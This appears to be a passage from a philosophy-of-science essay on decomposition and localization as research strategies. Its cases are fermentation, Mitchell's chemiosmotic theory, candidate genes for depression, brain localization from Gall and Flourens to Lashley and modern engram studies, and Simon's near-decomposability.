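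### Fermentation

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. *Building Interlevel Theories* (Bechtel, 1986) describes two rival 19th-century explanations of this process. Chemists such as Justus von Liebig looked for a substance that caused the change, encouraged by the discovery of diastase, which turns starch into sugar. Louis Pasteur and others argued that only living cells could ferment sugar, and views like theirs dominated by the end of the century.

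In *Alcoholic fermentation without yeast cells* (1897), Eduard Buchner reported fermentation in a liquid that contained no cells. He ground a kilogram of brewer's yeast with sand, squeezed the paste at pressures of up to 500 atmospheres, and collected half a liter of juice. When he added sugar, the mixture began to give off carbon dioxide within an hour and continued for days. The juice still fermented sugar after passing through a filter that holds back yeast cells, and chloroform did not stop the fermentation. Like living yeast, it fermented glucose, fructose and maltose but not lactose.

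Buchner concluded that fermentation doesn't need anything as complicated as a yeast cell, and he attributed it to a single dissolved protein, which he named zymase. His work showed that fermentation can happen without cells, but it gave little reason to think that only one protein was responsible. He admitted that he had done too few experiments to settle the nature of the active substance. Neumeister and Wroblewski argued, correctly, that several enzymes were involved. They also thought that the enzymes formed complex structures in living matter, and Buchner's side rejected the whole view because it seemed to bring back the idea that living matter was special. *Enzymes*, a chapter in an early textbook, attributed fermentation to "a special enzyme or mixture of enzymes."

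Fermentation in the juice soon slowed down. According to *Existiert ein Coenzym für die Zymase* ("Does zymase have a coenzyme?"), an early German paper, adding boiled juice could double the rate. Boiling destroys enzymes, so zymase could not be working alone. In 1906, Arthur Harden and William Young showed that the juice needed phosphate and a small molecule that survives heating, which they called a coenzyme. When they added phosphate, the juice gave off extra carbon dioxide in proportion to the amount added, and then fermentation slowed again. Harden still called Buchner's discovery "epoch-making" in the preface to *Alcoholic Fermentation* (1914), since the cell-free result still held even though a single enzyme could not explain it.

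The added phosphate had attached to sugar, forming hexosediphosphate, a compound with two phosphates. This compound is a step in fermentation, but Harden and Young ruled it out because it fermented very slowly when they put it in the juice. The accepted rule was that an intermediate had to ferment as quickly as sugar. Bechtel explains that making the juice had destroyed enzymes the process needed. A living cell constantly uses ATP, the molecule that carries energy to most of its activities, and this frees phosphate for more fermentation. The juice had lost most of the enzymes that use ATP, so the phosphate stayed on the sugar. In 1945, the biochemist Otto Meyerhof added an enzyme that splits ATP, and the juice fermented the compound steadily. The slow fermentation that misled Harden and Young was a result of separating fermentation from the rest of the cell.

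After excluding phosphate, biochemists looked for a simple chain of reactions in which each product becomes the starting material for the next. Neuberg and Kerb proposed the most widely accepted chain in 1914. In their scheme, sugar splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal, which become pyruvic acid, then acetaldehyde, then alcohol. Living yeast can't ferment methylglyoxal, so the rule that had excluded hexosediphosphate should have excluded methylglyoxal too. Supporters replied that a substance may behave differently when added from outside than when made inside the cell. This was reasonable, but a similar argument would have justified keeping hexosediphosphate. The scheme remained the standard account for about 20 years.

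The account that replaced it came mainly from research on muscle, which breaks down sugar by nearly the same reactions. Gustav Embden found that muscle juice produces lactic acid and phosphoric acid in equal amounts, and he suspected that both came from a sugar with phosphate attached. In 1933, he proposed a pathway in which the intermediates carry phosphate. Other researchers had already isolated compounds that fit it, but one of them had taken his for a side product. Embden's clue was itself misleading, because most of the phosphate that working muscle releases comes from ATP and a related compound. Meyerhof and his colleague Karl Lohmann had proposed a year earlier that phosphate carries energy from one reaction to another, and by 1939 biochemists had worked out the main steps:

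1. Two molecules of ATP each give a phosphate to a molecule of sugar and become ADP.
2. The sugar splits into two smaller molecules, each with one phosphate.
3. Each of these passes hydrogen to NAD⁺, which had been part of Harden and Young's coenzyme, and picks up a second phosphate.
4. The four phosphates pass to ADP, which makes four molecules of ATP and leaves pyruvic acid.
5. The pyruvic acid loses carbon dioxide, and the remainder takes back the hydrogen and becomes alcohol, which restores the NAD⁺.

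The late steps therefore supply the NAD⁺ that the early steps need. If a yeast cell had 100 molecules of NAD⁺ and no way to restore them, it could ferment only 50 molecules of sugar.

Biochemists studying fermentation assumed too few parts in 1897 and too few interactions after that, and they took about 40 years to correct both mistakes. The account that replaced theirs still has parts, including about a dozen enzymes that can be purified and studied. *Dynamics and Decomposition* describes this as a common path, in which researchers credit one component with the whole activity, then several components in a line, and then discover feedback among them. Biochemists therefore misdescribed fermentation, but the case does not add to m.

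Bechtel thinks that biochemists in the 1930s partly returned to Pasteur's side because they came to see the cell as an organized system. He also thinks they could not have done so if others had not first isolated the reactions, since Pasteur's side had no research strategy of its own. White (2016) argues in *Decomposing complexity* that near-decomposability is the wrong test for a pathway like this, and that Bechtel and Richardson make too much of feedback. He would test whether each part follows the same causal law inside the pathway as it does in isolation, and he suspects that parts often don't. But Harden and Young's juice supports Bechtel's emphasis on organization better than it supports White's suspicion. As far as anyone knows, the enzymes left in the juice worked normally, and fermentation slowed because the juice lacked the reactions that would have renewed the enzymes' supplies.

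### Oxidative phosphorylation

Fermenting a molecule of sugar yields a net two molecules of ATP. Breaking it down completely with oxygen yields about 30, most of them made in the mitochondria. Proteins in the mitochondrion's inner membrane, called the respiratory chain, pass electrons from food molecules to oxygen, which releases energy. The enzyme ATP synthase uses this energy to make ATP by attaching phosphate to ADP. The whole process is called oxidative phosphorylation, and for decades nobody knew what carried the energy from the chain to the synthase.

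Most biochemists expected to find another chemical compound, because fermentation works that way. In 1939, as Bechtel recounts, Negelein and Brömel found that one step of fermentation stores the energy of an oxidation in a phosphate compound, which then transfers the phosphate to ADP. E. C. Slater proposed a similar mechanism for the respiratory chain in 1953. As electrons passed along the chain, a carrier would form a high-energy bond with an unknown substance, which he called C, and breaking this bond would provide the energy to make ATP.

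There was good indirect evidence for such an intermediate. Mitochondria treated with dinitrophenol keep using oxygen but stop making ATP, as we would expect if dinitrophenol destroyed the intermediate. Mitochondria also exchange radioactive phosphate with the phosphate in ATP, as they would if the last step were reversible. They also seemed to make three molecules of ATP for each pair of electrons that NADH (the form of NAD⁺ that carries hydrogen) gave to the chain. The yield would be a whole number if the chain formed an intermediate at three places and each one made one ATP.

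Laboratories searched for the intermediate for about 20 years. In the early 1960s, Paul Boyer's group thought they might have found it when they detected phosphate attached to histidine, an amino acid, in a mitochondrial protein. The protein turned out to be an enzyme that makes ATP or a similar molecule in a different way, as part of the citric acid cycle.

Peter Mitchell, a British biochemist, proposed in 1961 that no such intermediate exists. He thought the respiratory chain moves protons (hydrogen ions) out across the inner membrane, which is nearly impermeable to them. The inside becomes negatively charged and more alkaline than the outside, so protons tend to flow back. They can do so through ATP synthase, and their flow provides the energy to make ATP. Mitchell expressed the stored energy as a voltage, which at room temperature is roughly:

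proton-motive force (in millivolts) = voltage across the membrane + 59 × difference in pH

In a mitochondrion with a voltage of 150 millivolts and a pH difference of 0.5 across its inner membrane, the proton-motive force is about 180 millivolts. A mole of protons flowing back releases about 17 kilojoules, and making a mole of ATP in a cell takes about 50 kilojoules, so each ATP needs about three protons. Because all the protons go into one store, there is no reason to expect a whole-number yield of ATP. Later measurements put the yield at about 2.5 molecules for each pair of electrons from NADH.

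Mitchell's proposal also explained why the search had failed. To isolate a compound, a biochemist has to break the mitochondria open and separate their contents, as Buchner had done with yeast. But a membrane with holes still passes electrons to oxygen and makes no ATP. If Mitchell was right, the protons were leaking back through the holes without passing through the synthase. Someone who believed in the intermediate would instead suppose that the damage had destroyed it or washed away a protein it needed. Some pieces of membrane close up again into sealed bubbles and can still make ATP, which made it easy to overlook the importance of the seal. Dinitrophenol has the same effect as a hole because it carries protons across the membrane.

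Two experiments were especially persuasive. Chloroplasts make ATP in a similar way, using light. In 1966, Jagendorf and Uribe soaked membranes from spinach chloroplasts in acid and then moved them to an alkaline solution in the dark. The membranes made ATP although no light was driving electrons through them. In 1974, Racker and Stoeckenius built artificial bubbles that contained ATP synthase from cow hearts and bacteriorhodopsin, a protein from a salt-loving microbe that pumps protons when light strikes it. The bubbles made ATP in the light. They had no respiratory chain, and proteins from a cow and a microbe are unlikely to have shared a chemical intermediate.

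In 1977, Slater, Boyer, Mitchell and others published a joint review of the subject, and Mitchell won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the next year. The chemical account had lasted more than 20 years, 16 of them after Mitchell's proposal. Mitchell also got some details wrong. He thought protons took a direct part in the reaction that makes ATP, but they turn part of the synthase like a rotor. For years he also disputed the evidence that cytochrome oxidase, the last enzyme in the chain, pumps protons.

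Biochemists were right that one set of proteins releases energy and another uses it. Racker's group had even removed a piece of the synthase, which stopped the membranes from making ATP, and restored the activity by putting the piece back. But biochemists mistakenly looked for a substance that linked the two sets of proteins. The link was a difference between the two sides of a closed membrane, which no single molecule contains. Mitchell's account is in one respect easier to divide than the one it replaced. The chain and the synthase affect each other strongly, but almost entirely through the proton-motive force, so someone studying the synthase needs only one number to describe the chain's activity. Similarly, an observer in Simon's building needs only the average temperature of the next room.

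### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies put the heritability of depression, the share of variation in people's risk due to genetic differences, at about 37%. From the early 1990s, researchers looked for the genes responsible by choosing likely candidates and comparing people who had different versions of them. The most popular candidate was *SLC6A4*, which codes for a protein that removes serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Many antidepressants act on this protein. Border and colleagues (2019) note in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* that the gene was also practical to study because its best-known variant, 5-HTTLPR, is common and relatively easy to detect.

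Early studies found associations, but replications were inconsistent. To explain this, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed in 2003 that the short version of 5-HTTLPR made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events, so its effect would depend on their experiences. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, written in 2013, counted more than 1,500 publications on genetic associations with depression and almost 200 tested genes. Of 26 genes with meta-analyses, seven showed a statistically significant association. Chance alone would produce one or two, so some of the associations looked real.

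Most of the studies were far too small. In a genome-wide study from 2018, the variant with the strongest signal raised the odds of depression by a factor of only 1.044. Border and colleagues report that a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Among 103 studies of interactions between genes and environment from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345 people.

If half of the 345 people are depressed and the two versions of the gene are equally common, an estimated odds ratio has to reach about 1.35 to be statistically significant. Any significant result for a variant like the one above would therefore exaggerate its effect about eightfold. The study would get a significant result about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the variant had no effect. Interactions are usually even harder to detect. Yet 65% of the 103 studies reported positive results. Of the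 new findings, 96% were significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier ones. Publication favored significant results, and most of those published were false positives.

Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression. They used data on 621,214 people, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264, and registered their analyses in advance. For each of the 16 genes for which earlier studies had clearly favored one variant, they ran eight tests of the variant's direct effect and 32 of its interaction with trauma or hardship, 640 tests in all. At their threshold of about 0.3%, they would expect two positive results by chance alone. One test was positive, for a variant that lowered the score for current symptoms by 1.7% per copy. Their list included five of the seven genes that had passed the earlier meta-analyses, and none of the variants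 they tested in those five reached the threshold. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

One objection is that large studies measure depression and stress badly. Moffitt and Caspi (2014), in *Bias in a protocol for a meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, had already objected to a plan that excluded studies with fewer than 300 participants. Border and colleagues simulated measurement error and found that they would still have detected effects large enough for the small studies to find, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been decided by coin toss. Their measures also detected the well-established effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.66. *Highs and lows* offers a narrower defense, that 5-HTTLPR may have larger effects on something more basic than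 a diagnosis, such as sensitivity to daily events. The simulation doesn't address this possibility, but supporting it would require a large study of the more basic trait.

Small studies continue to appear. *Anxiety and Depression Traits Are Moderated by a Sex-Dependent Genetic Interaction* (2026) reports an interaction between 5-HTTLPR and a second gene in 271 people, but notes that its effect sizes may be inflated. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, calls a large and reliable interaction with any single common variant statistically unlikely.

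### What replaced the candidate genes

Genome-wide studies test millions of variants without choosing genes in advance. The largest for depression, *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), compared 688,808 people who had depression with about 4.4 million who did not. It found associations in 635 regions of the genome, nearly all with very small effects. Results for anxiety are similar. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of quantitatively measured generalized anxiety symptoms* (2026) found 80 variants in data on 693,869 people, and the strongest changed symptom scores by 0.014 standard deviations per copy. *Genome-wide association study of major anxiety disorders in 122,341 European-ancestry cases* (Strom, Verhulst and colleagues, 2026) found associations in 58 regions.

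Rare variants might still have large effects, but a search of the protein-coding DNA of 470,000 people found no gene that affects the risk of depression and related disorders (*Analysis of 470,000 exome-sequenced cases and controls fails to identify any genes*). The 100 most promising genes from the first 200,000 people showed no association in the remaining 270,000. The same method found genes for high blood pressure, including *DBH*, which is also among the 18 failed candidates for depression. The method can therefore find individual genes when their effects are large enough, although the search's vague definition of depression may have hidden some genes.

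One of the old candidates, the dopamine receptor gene *DRD2*, did turn out well. It was the only one of the 18 for which Border and colleagues found a significant effect for the gene as a whole, in one of their two main samples. In the 2025 study it had the strongest association of any gene. That study linked 1,568 of 18,737 genes to depression, so we would expect one or two of any 18 genes to be among them. The chance that one of the 18 would rank first is only about one in a thousand, which suggests that the researchers who chose *DRD2* had some insight. But a neighboring gene, *NCAM1*, scored about as well on a measure of which gene in a region is responsible, and even if *DRD2* is the right gene, that would not make it a major cause of depression.

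Existing theory could already explain a trait with so many causes. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* credits R. A. Fisher with showing in 1918 that many genes with small effects can together produce continuous variation. The surprise, which Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) pointed out in *An expanded view of complex traits*, was that the signals for a typical complex trait spread across most of the genome, including near many genes with no obvious connection to disease.

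They called their explanation the omnigenic model. As *Twelve years of GWAS discoveries for osteoporosis and related traits* describes it, core genes affect a trait directly, and the other genes active in the relevant cells affect it slightly by changing how active the core genes are. If ten core genes each contributed 1 unit to the genetic variation in a trait and 5,000 other genes each contributed 0.01, the core genes would contribute 10 units and the others 50, so five sixths of the genetic variation would lie outside the core. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) formalized the model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*.

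Researchers still dispute whether traits like depression have a small core of genes. Wray (2018) questions whether it is useful to assume that only a few genes play key roles in a complex disease. The best evidence for a core comes from simpler traits, such as the level of urate in the blood, which is much closer than depression to the chemistry of a single pathway. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that even urate levels depend on a very large number of variants, but it also identified core genes.

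Researchers who studied candidate genes for depression looked for the wrong parts because they expected a handful of genes to have large effects. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), Matthew Keller, senior author of the 2019 study, stresses that depression is heritable but that each of the many variants involved has a tiny effect. A test as large as the 2019 study came nearly 30 years after the first candidate studies. Researchers had also considered interactions, but the 2003 hypothesis, which was about one, failed along with the rest.

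The account that replaced the candidate genes still divides the problem, because researchers calculate a person's genetic risk by adding up the small effects of all the variants the person carries. In the 2025 study, people in the top tenth of these scores had about five times the odds of depression of those in the bottom tenth. Like the heat patterns that covered the whole of Simon's building, this way of dividing the problem doesn't assign depression to a few places in the genome. It also doesn't show that the genes work separately in the cell, because each variant's effect is an average over people with many different combinations of other genes. The scores accounted for 5.8% of the variation in risk and all common variants together for 8.4%, far below the 37% from twin studies. Rare variants, interactions among genes or errors in the twin estimates could each account for part of the difference.

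## Brain localization, and what case histories can show

Biochemists who studied fermentation and ATP often looked for the wrong parts, but there were parts to find. Brain researchers have made the same mistake, and have also denied that a region has specialized parts when it does. Tizard, in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, describes how opinion swung between localization theories, in which specific parts of the brain control specific functions, and field theories, in which the brain acts as a single unit. She warns against exaggerating the contrast, because even the field theorists accepted some localization.

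### Gall's faculties and Flourens's experiments

Around 1800, the Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall proposed that the mind consists of separate faculties, such as verbal memory and destructiveness, and that each has its own organ on the surface of the brain. He eventually listed 27. He also thought that a stronger faculty has a larger organ and that the skull follows the shape of the brain, so an examiner could judge people's abilities from the bumps on their heads. His followers called the theory phrenology.

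W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall*, a textbook page, traces the idea to Gall's school days. Classmates with especially good verbal memories had protruding eyes, and Gall later inferred that an enlarged organ behind the eyes was pushing them forward. He looked for other organs mainly by examining people with an unusual talent, or an unusual lack of one, and finding a bump or hollow to match.

Cases like these are easy to find even if the theory is false. Suppose one person in ten has prominent eyes, one in ten has an excellent memory, and the two traits are unrelated. Among 10,000 people, 100 will have both, enough for an enthusiast to fill a book with examples. To test the theory, he would also have to count the 900 people with prominent eyes and ordinary memories. He would then find that one in ten people with prominent eyes has an excellent memory, the same share as in everyone else. In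 2018, Oiwi Parker Jones and colleagues made comparisons of this kind using scans of thousands of people's heads, and found no support for phrenology.

In the 1820s, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens tested localization by removing parts of animals' brains and observing which abilities they lost. He found that the cerebellum coordinates movement, that the medulla, at the base of the brain, controls vital functions such as breathing, and that perception, memory and will depend on the two cerebral hemispheres. These results showed localization among the brain's main divisions. But when he cut away a pigeon's hemispheres layer by layer, its sight weakened with each cut, and when its sight was gone, so were its hearing and other faculties. He concluded that the hemispheres work as a single organ, with no localization within them.

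Gall pointed out that Flourens's experiment could not have detected separate organs. Suppose the hemispheres contain ten organs standing side by side like books on a shelf. Slicing a tenth off the top removes a tenth of each organ, so all ten faculties weaken together. Flourens would have seen the same decline whether or not the organs existed. Young, in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, agrees with Gall about this and adds that Flourens worked mainly with birds but applied his conclusions to people. Flourens also explained away contrary evidence: when Luigi Rolando made a pig's muscles contract by stimulating its hemispheres, Flourens replied that the current must have spread to the structures below.

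Flourens's view remained orthodox for more than forty years. Tizard attributes this partly to Flourens's crude techniques, since infection and swelling must have damaged more of the brain than he meant to remove. After he removed both hemispheres from one frog, it jumped into the same obstacle twenty times, although the operation hardly affects a frog if the surgeon prevents infection. The view also suited the common belief that the mind is indivisible, and Flourens dedicated his 1842 book against phrenology to the memory of Descartes.

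Scientists therefore paid little attention to evidence for localization. In the 18th century, the surgeon François Pourfour du Petit had damaged parts of dogs' brains and shown that an injury to one side paralyzes the opposite side of the body. Phrenology probably added to this neglect, because its critics welcomed Flourens's work both as a refutation of Gall and as proof that the hemispheres have no separate organs.

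### Broca and the map of the cortex

Gall's idea that speech depends on the frontal lobes survived him. The Paris physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud defended it and offered money to anyone who could show him the brain of a person who had lost their speech but had undamaged frontal lobes. In 1861, his former pupil Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had lost his speech and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Broca presented his views to the Paris Anthropological Society, where, according to W. W. Norton's *Localization Theory Revived*, most of the brain experts accepted Flourens's general argument. After finding damage in nearly the same place in a second patient, Broca was confident that the cortex, the outer layer of the hemispheres, contains many organs with different functions.

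Two patients were weak evidence, and Broca didn't know the full extent of their brain damage. The neurologist Pierre Marie later showed that one of them also had damage in another language area, and that the other's brain had atrophied throughout. Broca had preserved both brains without cutting them open. When Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned them in 2007, they found the damage extended far below the surface he had examined.

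Better evidence came in 1870, when Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied a weak electric current to the front part of dogs' cortex. The movement depended on which point they stimulated, and the pattern was similar from dog to dog. When they removed one of these areas, the dog had trouble making voluntary movements on the opposite side of its body.

Physiologists spent the next thirty years mapping the cortex, and most of their early localizations were wrong. David Ferrier placed vision in the angular gyrus, a fold in the parietal lobe. He assigned sensations from the internal organs to the occipital lobes at the back of the brain, which process vision. He had probably cut, without realizing it, the nerve fibers that lead to the occipital lobes. Hermann Munk reported that removing the frontal lobes paralyzed the trunk, Ferrier reported that it paralyzed the head and eye muscles, and Edward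 Schäfer found no detectable effect. In 1882, Friedrich Goltz concluded that no area of the cortex is exclusively concerned with any one sense or with the higher functions, and Tizard thinks a detached observer might have agreed with him.

In her view, physiologists found centers because they were already convinced centers existed. Biologists had recently begun to describe the body as a society of cells, and psychologists were describing thought as a combination of elementary ideas. So scientists accepted the unity of the hemispheres in the 1820s and their division into centers in the 1870s, both times before the evidence justified it. Later work showed that division was closer to the truth.

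### Lashley's search for memory

The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes and removed different amounts of cortex from different places. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* reports that the location of the damage made little difference overall. Larger removals impaired the rats more, especially in difficult mazes. In 1950, Lashley summed up decades of this work in *In Search of the Engram*. He had not found an engram, the physical trace of a memory, in any particular place. Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* reports that Lashley accepted that the first stages of sensation and the control of movement are localized. He thought that the remaining "association areas" worked together, so that performance fell in proportion to the amount of cortex lost.

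Even when every area of the cortex has its own job, the loss after an injury can depend only on how much cortex is removed, wherever the injury is. Suppose a rat uses five kinds of cue to find its way, a separate fifth of the cortex handles each one, and each contributes a fifth of the rat's score. Removing any one area lowers the score by a fifth, and removing any two lowers it by two fifths. Munk interpreted cortical damage similarly in 1890. He thought larger injuries reduce intelligence more because they destroy more of the separate groups of images stored in different places.

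Walter Hunter made this kind of objection to Lashley's work in 1930. Lashley replied with an experiment in which removing the visual cortex impaired even rats that were already blind. This is good evidence that the visual cortex does more than process sight, but it doesn't show that any other piece of cortex could have replaced it. Bechtel credits the later progress largely to recordings from single neurons. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and other researchers found areas farther forward that respond to motion, color, shape or the identity of an object.

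In 2012, Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues reactivated a particular memory in mice. They worked in the hippocampus, a structure that mammals need to form many kinds of memory:

1. They engineered mice so that, during a chosen period, active neurons in one part of the hippocampus would start to make a light-sensitive protein.
2. During that period, the mice received electric shocks in a chamber, which tagged the cells that were active as they learned to fear it.
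3. Later, the researchers put the mice in a different chamber, where they had no reason to be afraid, and shone light on the tagged cells through an optical fiber. The mice froze, as frightened mice do.

The light had no such effect when the cells had been tagged in a harmless chamber, even in mice that had learned to fear another one. Lashley's method could not have found these cells, because they are a small minority scattered among others, and cutting out a piece of tissue removes both.

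The experiment shows that these cells can trigger the memory, but not that the memory is stored only there. In 2022, Dheeraj Roy, Tonegawa and colleagues examined 247 regions of the mouse brain and identified 117 that probably held part of a single fear memory. Reactivating tagged cells in several regions at once produced stronger recall than reactivating them in one. Lashley was therefore right that a memory has no single location, but wrong to infer that its location hardly matters, because within each region the memory depends on particular cells.

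### The case for a fallible assumption

Bechtel and Richardson (*Discovering Complexity*, 1993; new edition 2010) do not claim that nature always divides into parts. In a passage quoted in Rice's *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (2019), they explain that anyone who pursues decomposition and localization is imposing an assumption on the system, namely that each component operates mainly according to its own principles. The assumption may be false, but they think that pursuing it in detail is a good way to find out where it fails.

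Ylikoski explains their reasoning in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*. Investigators should start with the simplest hypothesis, that one part is responsible for the whole activity. If it fails, finding out why will tell them something about how the system is organized. A complicated hypothesis can fail in many ways, so its failure is harder to interpret. Ylikoski thinks failure can be more informative than success, because a successful localization of this kind shows where something happens but not how. If localization keeps failing, investigators can redefine the system or the activity they are trying to explain. As a last resort, they can give up the idea that the system is modular.

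Language is the best example of this among the brain cases. Many researchers thought Broca had found the place responsible for language as a whole. In 1874, Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but had trouble understanding speech, and whose damage lay farther back in the brain. He therefore divided language into several tasks with different locations, so the simple hypothesis led to a better one only 13 years after Broca's first report.

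Phrenology is a worse example. Its followers pursued their assumption in great detail for decades without finding their error, because they collected cases that fit. Flourens's slicing had the same weakness in the other direction, since it would have suggested a single organ whatever the hemispheres were like. So the defense works only when investigators use a method that could contradict their assumption. Fermentation is an intermediate case. Experiments with boiled juice soon showed biochemists that one enzyme was not enough, but experiments with the same juice also misled them about phosphate for decades.

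A more serious problem is that none of these cases shows that investigators would have noticed if there had been no separable parts at all. In every case, they corrected their mistakes by finding other parts or by finding how the parts interact. In Ylikoski's account, a failed localization means that the investigator has divided the system wrongly or not far enough. He says that people should start to worry if attempts fail "again and again", but he also expects constant failures in a field as young as cognitive neuroscience. Someone who followed this advice could spend a very long time searching a system without separable parts.

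*Decomposing the brain* (2002) takes a similar position against the psychologist William Uttal, who doubts in *The New Phrenology* that mental operations can be divided into elementary ones with distinct locations. The paper argues that neuroscientists are likely to succeed by revising decompositions that are probably too simple and incorrect. Ylikoski adds that nobody really knows how to study a system that can't be decomposed. That is a good reason to try decomposition first, but it doesn't make the brain any more likely to be decomposable.

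Bechtel's later work on the brain is better evidence for the defense. He concluded that brain regions are specialized but do not form a nearly decomposable system in Simon's sense. Researchers had identified 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys and about 300 connections between them, which *Dynamics and Decomposition* puts at roughly a third of those possible. About as many connections run backward through the supposed stages of processing as forward. Bechtel thinks the brain is a "small-world" network, with dense local clusters and a few long-distance links. In a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to its ten nearest neighbors, two nodes are about 50 steps apart on average. Redirecting 1% of the links at random more than halves this distance but leaves the local clusters almost intact.

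If Bechtel is right, what one region does depends substantially on what the others are doing. Neuroscientists learned this by mapping the regions and their connections, so here the search for parts produced evidence against the assumption behind it. But near-decomposability depends on the strength of connections, which a count doesn't measure. Nikola Markov and colleagues later found that connections between macaque areas vary in strength by several orders of magnitude, and that most of the neurons that send signals to any one spot are in the same area as that spot. The macaque cortex may therefore be closer to Simon's building than the number of connections suggests.

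### Which mistakes become visible

A system may or may not have separable parts, and investigators may or may not assume that it does, which gives four combinations.

| | Investigators assume separable parts | Investigators assume no separable parts |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has them** | They find the parts, often after finding the wrong ones (fermentation, Ferrier on vision) | Someone else eventually finds the parts (Flourens on the hemispheres) |
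| **The system does not have them** | They report parts that are not there, and nobody notices until someone explains the system another way | They are right, but have little to publish unless they can explain the system without parts |

Historical cases for the top row are easy to find. Phrenology belongs there because the cortex does have specialized areas, and Gall's mistake was about which ones. There are far fewer recorded cases for the bottom row because people usually recognize a mistake only once they have a better account. Familiar methods can produce that account if a system has separable parts, but otherwise people need a different kind of explanation. Such explanations exist, and *Constraints on Localization as an Explanatory Strategy in the Biological Sciences* argues that some in neuroscience involve neither localization nor decomposition. For many systems, though, nobody has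 found one.

This can make a list of known mistakes misleading. Suppose investigators have wrongly denied that 100 systems have parts and wrongly reported parts in another 100. If someone has since corrected 80 of the denials and 10 of the reports, a historian will know of 90 mistakes, 80 of them wrong denials. She could reasonably but wrongly conclude that people who doubt localization are usually mistaken. If she used her list to estimate m in the odds formula, she would count only 10 of the 100 relevant errors.

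Recent mistakes of both kinds are also missing from case histories, because mistakes can take decades to discover. It took about forty years to correct Flourens and about sixty to find cells that Lashley's method had missed. Historians choose their cases, too. Bechtel and Richardson arranged theirs to show how explanations develop, with a late chapter on networks whose behavior seems to emerge from their connections. Their book is useful for learning how a particular mistake arose and what evidence exposed it, but its mix of cases reflects what they wanted to illustrate.

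### Elsasser and Simon

The physicist Walter Elsasser thought that living cells belong in the bottom row. In *The Physical Foundation of Biology* (1958), he argued that the detailed structure of protein molecules affects enzyme reactions and, through them, the whole cell. Simon objected in a footnote that Elsasser had ignored how much hierarchy simplifies the description of a complex system. He also distinguished his own holism, which was only a matter of practical difficulty, from Elsasser's view that organisms follow regularities that nobody could derive from physics.

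Few biologists adopted that conclusion, but some of Elsasser's reasoning has held up. Whether microscopic differences average out depends largely on the number of molecules. If a cell makes and destroys a molecule at random and has 10,000 copies on average, the number typically varies by about 100, or 1%. If it averages only ten copies, the number typically varies by about three, or 30%. Cells contain thousands of copies of many enzymes, but they usually have only one or two copies of each gene, and bacteria have only about ten copies of some proteins that control genes.

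In 1957, Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner showed that a bacterial culture producing half the maximum amount of the enzyme that digests lactose can be a mixture of cells that make the full amount and cells that make almost none. The descendants of each kind can stay that way for many generations. In 2008, Paul Choi, Sunney Xie and colleagues traced the switch to full production to a single molecular event. When a protein that blocks the relevant genes comes completely off the DNA, the cell makes a burst of another protein, which brings in more of the chemical that keeps those genes active. The cell's long-run state therefore depends on one molecule at one moment, which contradicts Simon's proposition that, in the long run, each part depends on the others only in aggregate.

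Simon's reply has been the better guide to research. Most metabolic reactions settle within seconds, while a cell takes minutes or hours to change how much of a protein it contains, so biologists routinely treat metabolism as settled when they study the slower changes. They have also traced some microscopic details to their effects on the whole body. In sickle cell disease, a change in one of the 146 amino acids in hemoglobin's beta chain distorts red blood cells, which block small vessels and damage organs. The effect reaches every level, as Elsasser expected, but biologists could follow it one step at a time.

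The evidence available in 1962 was also biased toward Simon's view. Biochemists usually measured the contents of millions or billions of cells at once, which averages out the differences between cells, even those that matter to the individual cell. Someone who measured the total enzyme in a culture like Novick and Weiner's would have concluded that every cell was working at half speed.

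## Systems that work without separable parts

Simon conjectured that some important complex systems lack nearly separate parts and that such systems largely escape people's observation and understanding. No example can fully confirm both claims, because anyone who can point to such a system has already observed it. At most, we can hope to find a system that clearly works but that people have tried and failed to explain by its parts.

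### Aggregate, composed and evolved systems

In 1970, 15 years before *The Dialectical Biologist*, Richard Levins sorted complex systems into three kinds. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, quotes his definitions and builds on them:

- In an aggregate system, the property of interest is a statistic of the parts, such as a total or an average. The parts may affect one another physically, but not in ways that matter to the question.
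- In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, the arrangement of the parts matters, but an investigator can learn everything she needs to know about each part by studying it in isolation.
- In an evolved system, the parts have evolved together and are "not even obviously separable". It may be hard to decide what the relevant parts are.

A composed system can fail Simon's test. If we connect a 10-volt battery to resistors of 2 and 3 ohms in a single loop, the current is 2 amps. If we replace the 3-ohm resistor with an 8-ohm one, the current through the 2-ohm resistor falls to 1 amp, although its resistance hasn't changed. The resistors affect each other strongly, so the circuit is not nearly decomposable. But it is easy to analyze, because each resistor follows the same law in the circuit as it does alone. Only Levins's third kind is a good candidate for the systems that Simon thought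 we might fail to notice or understand.

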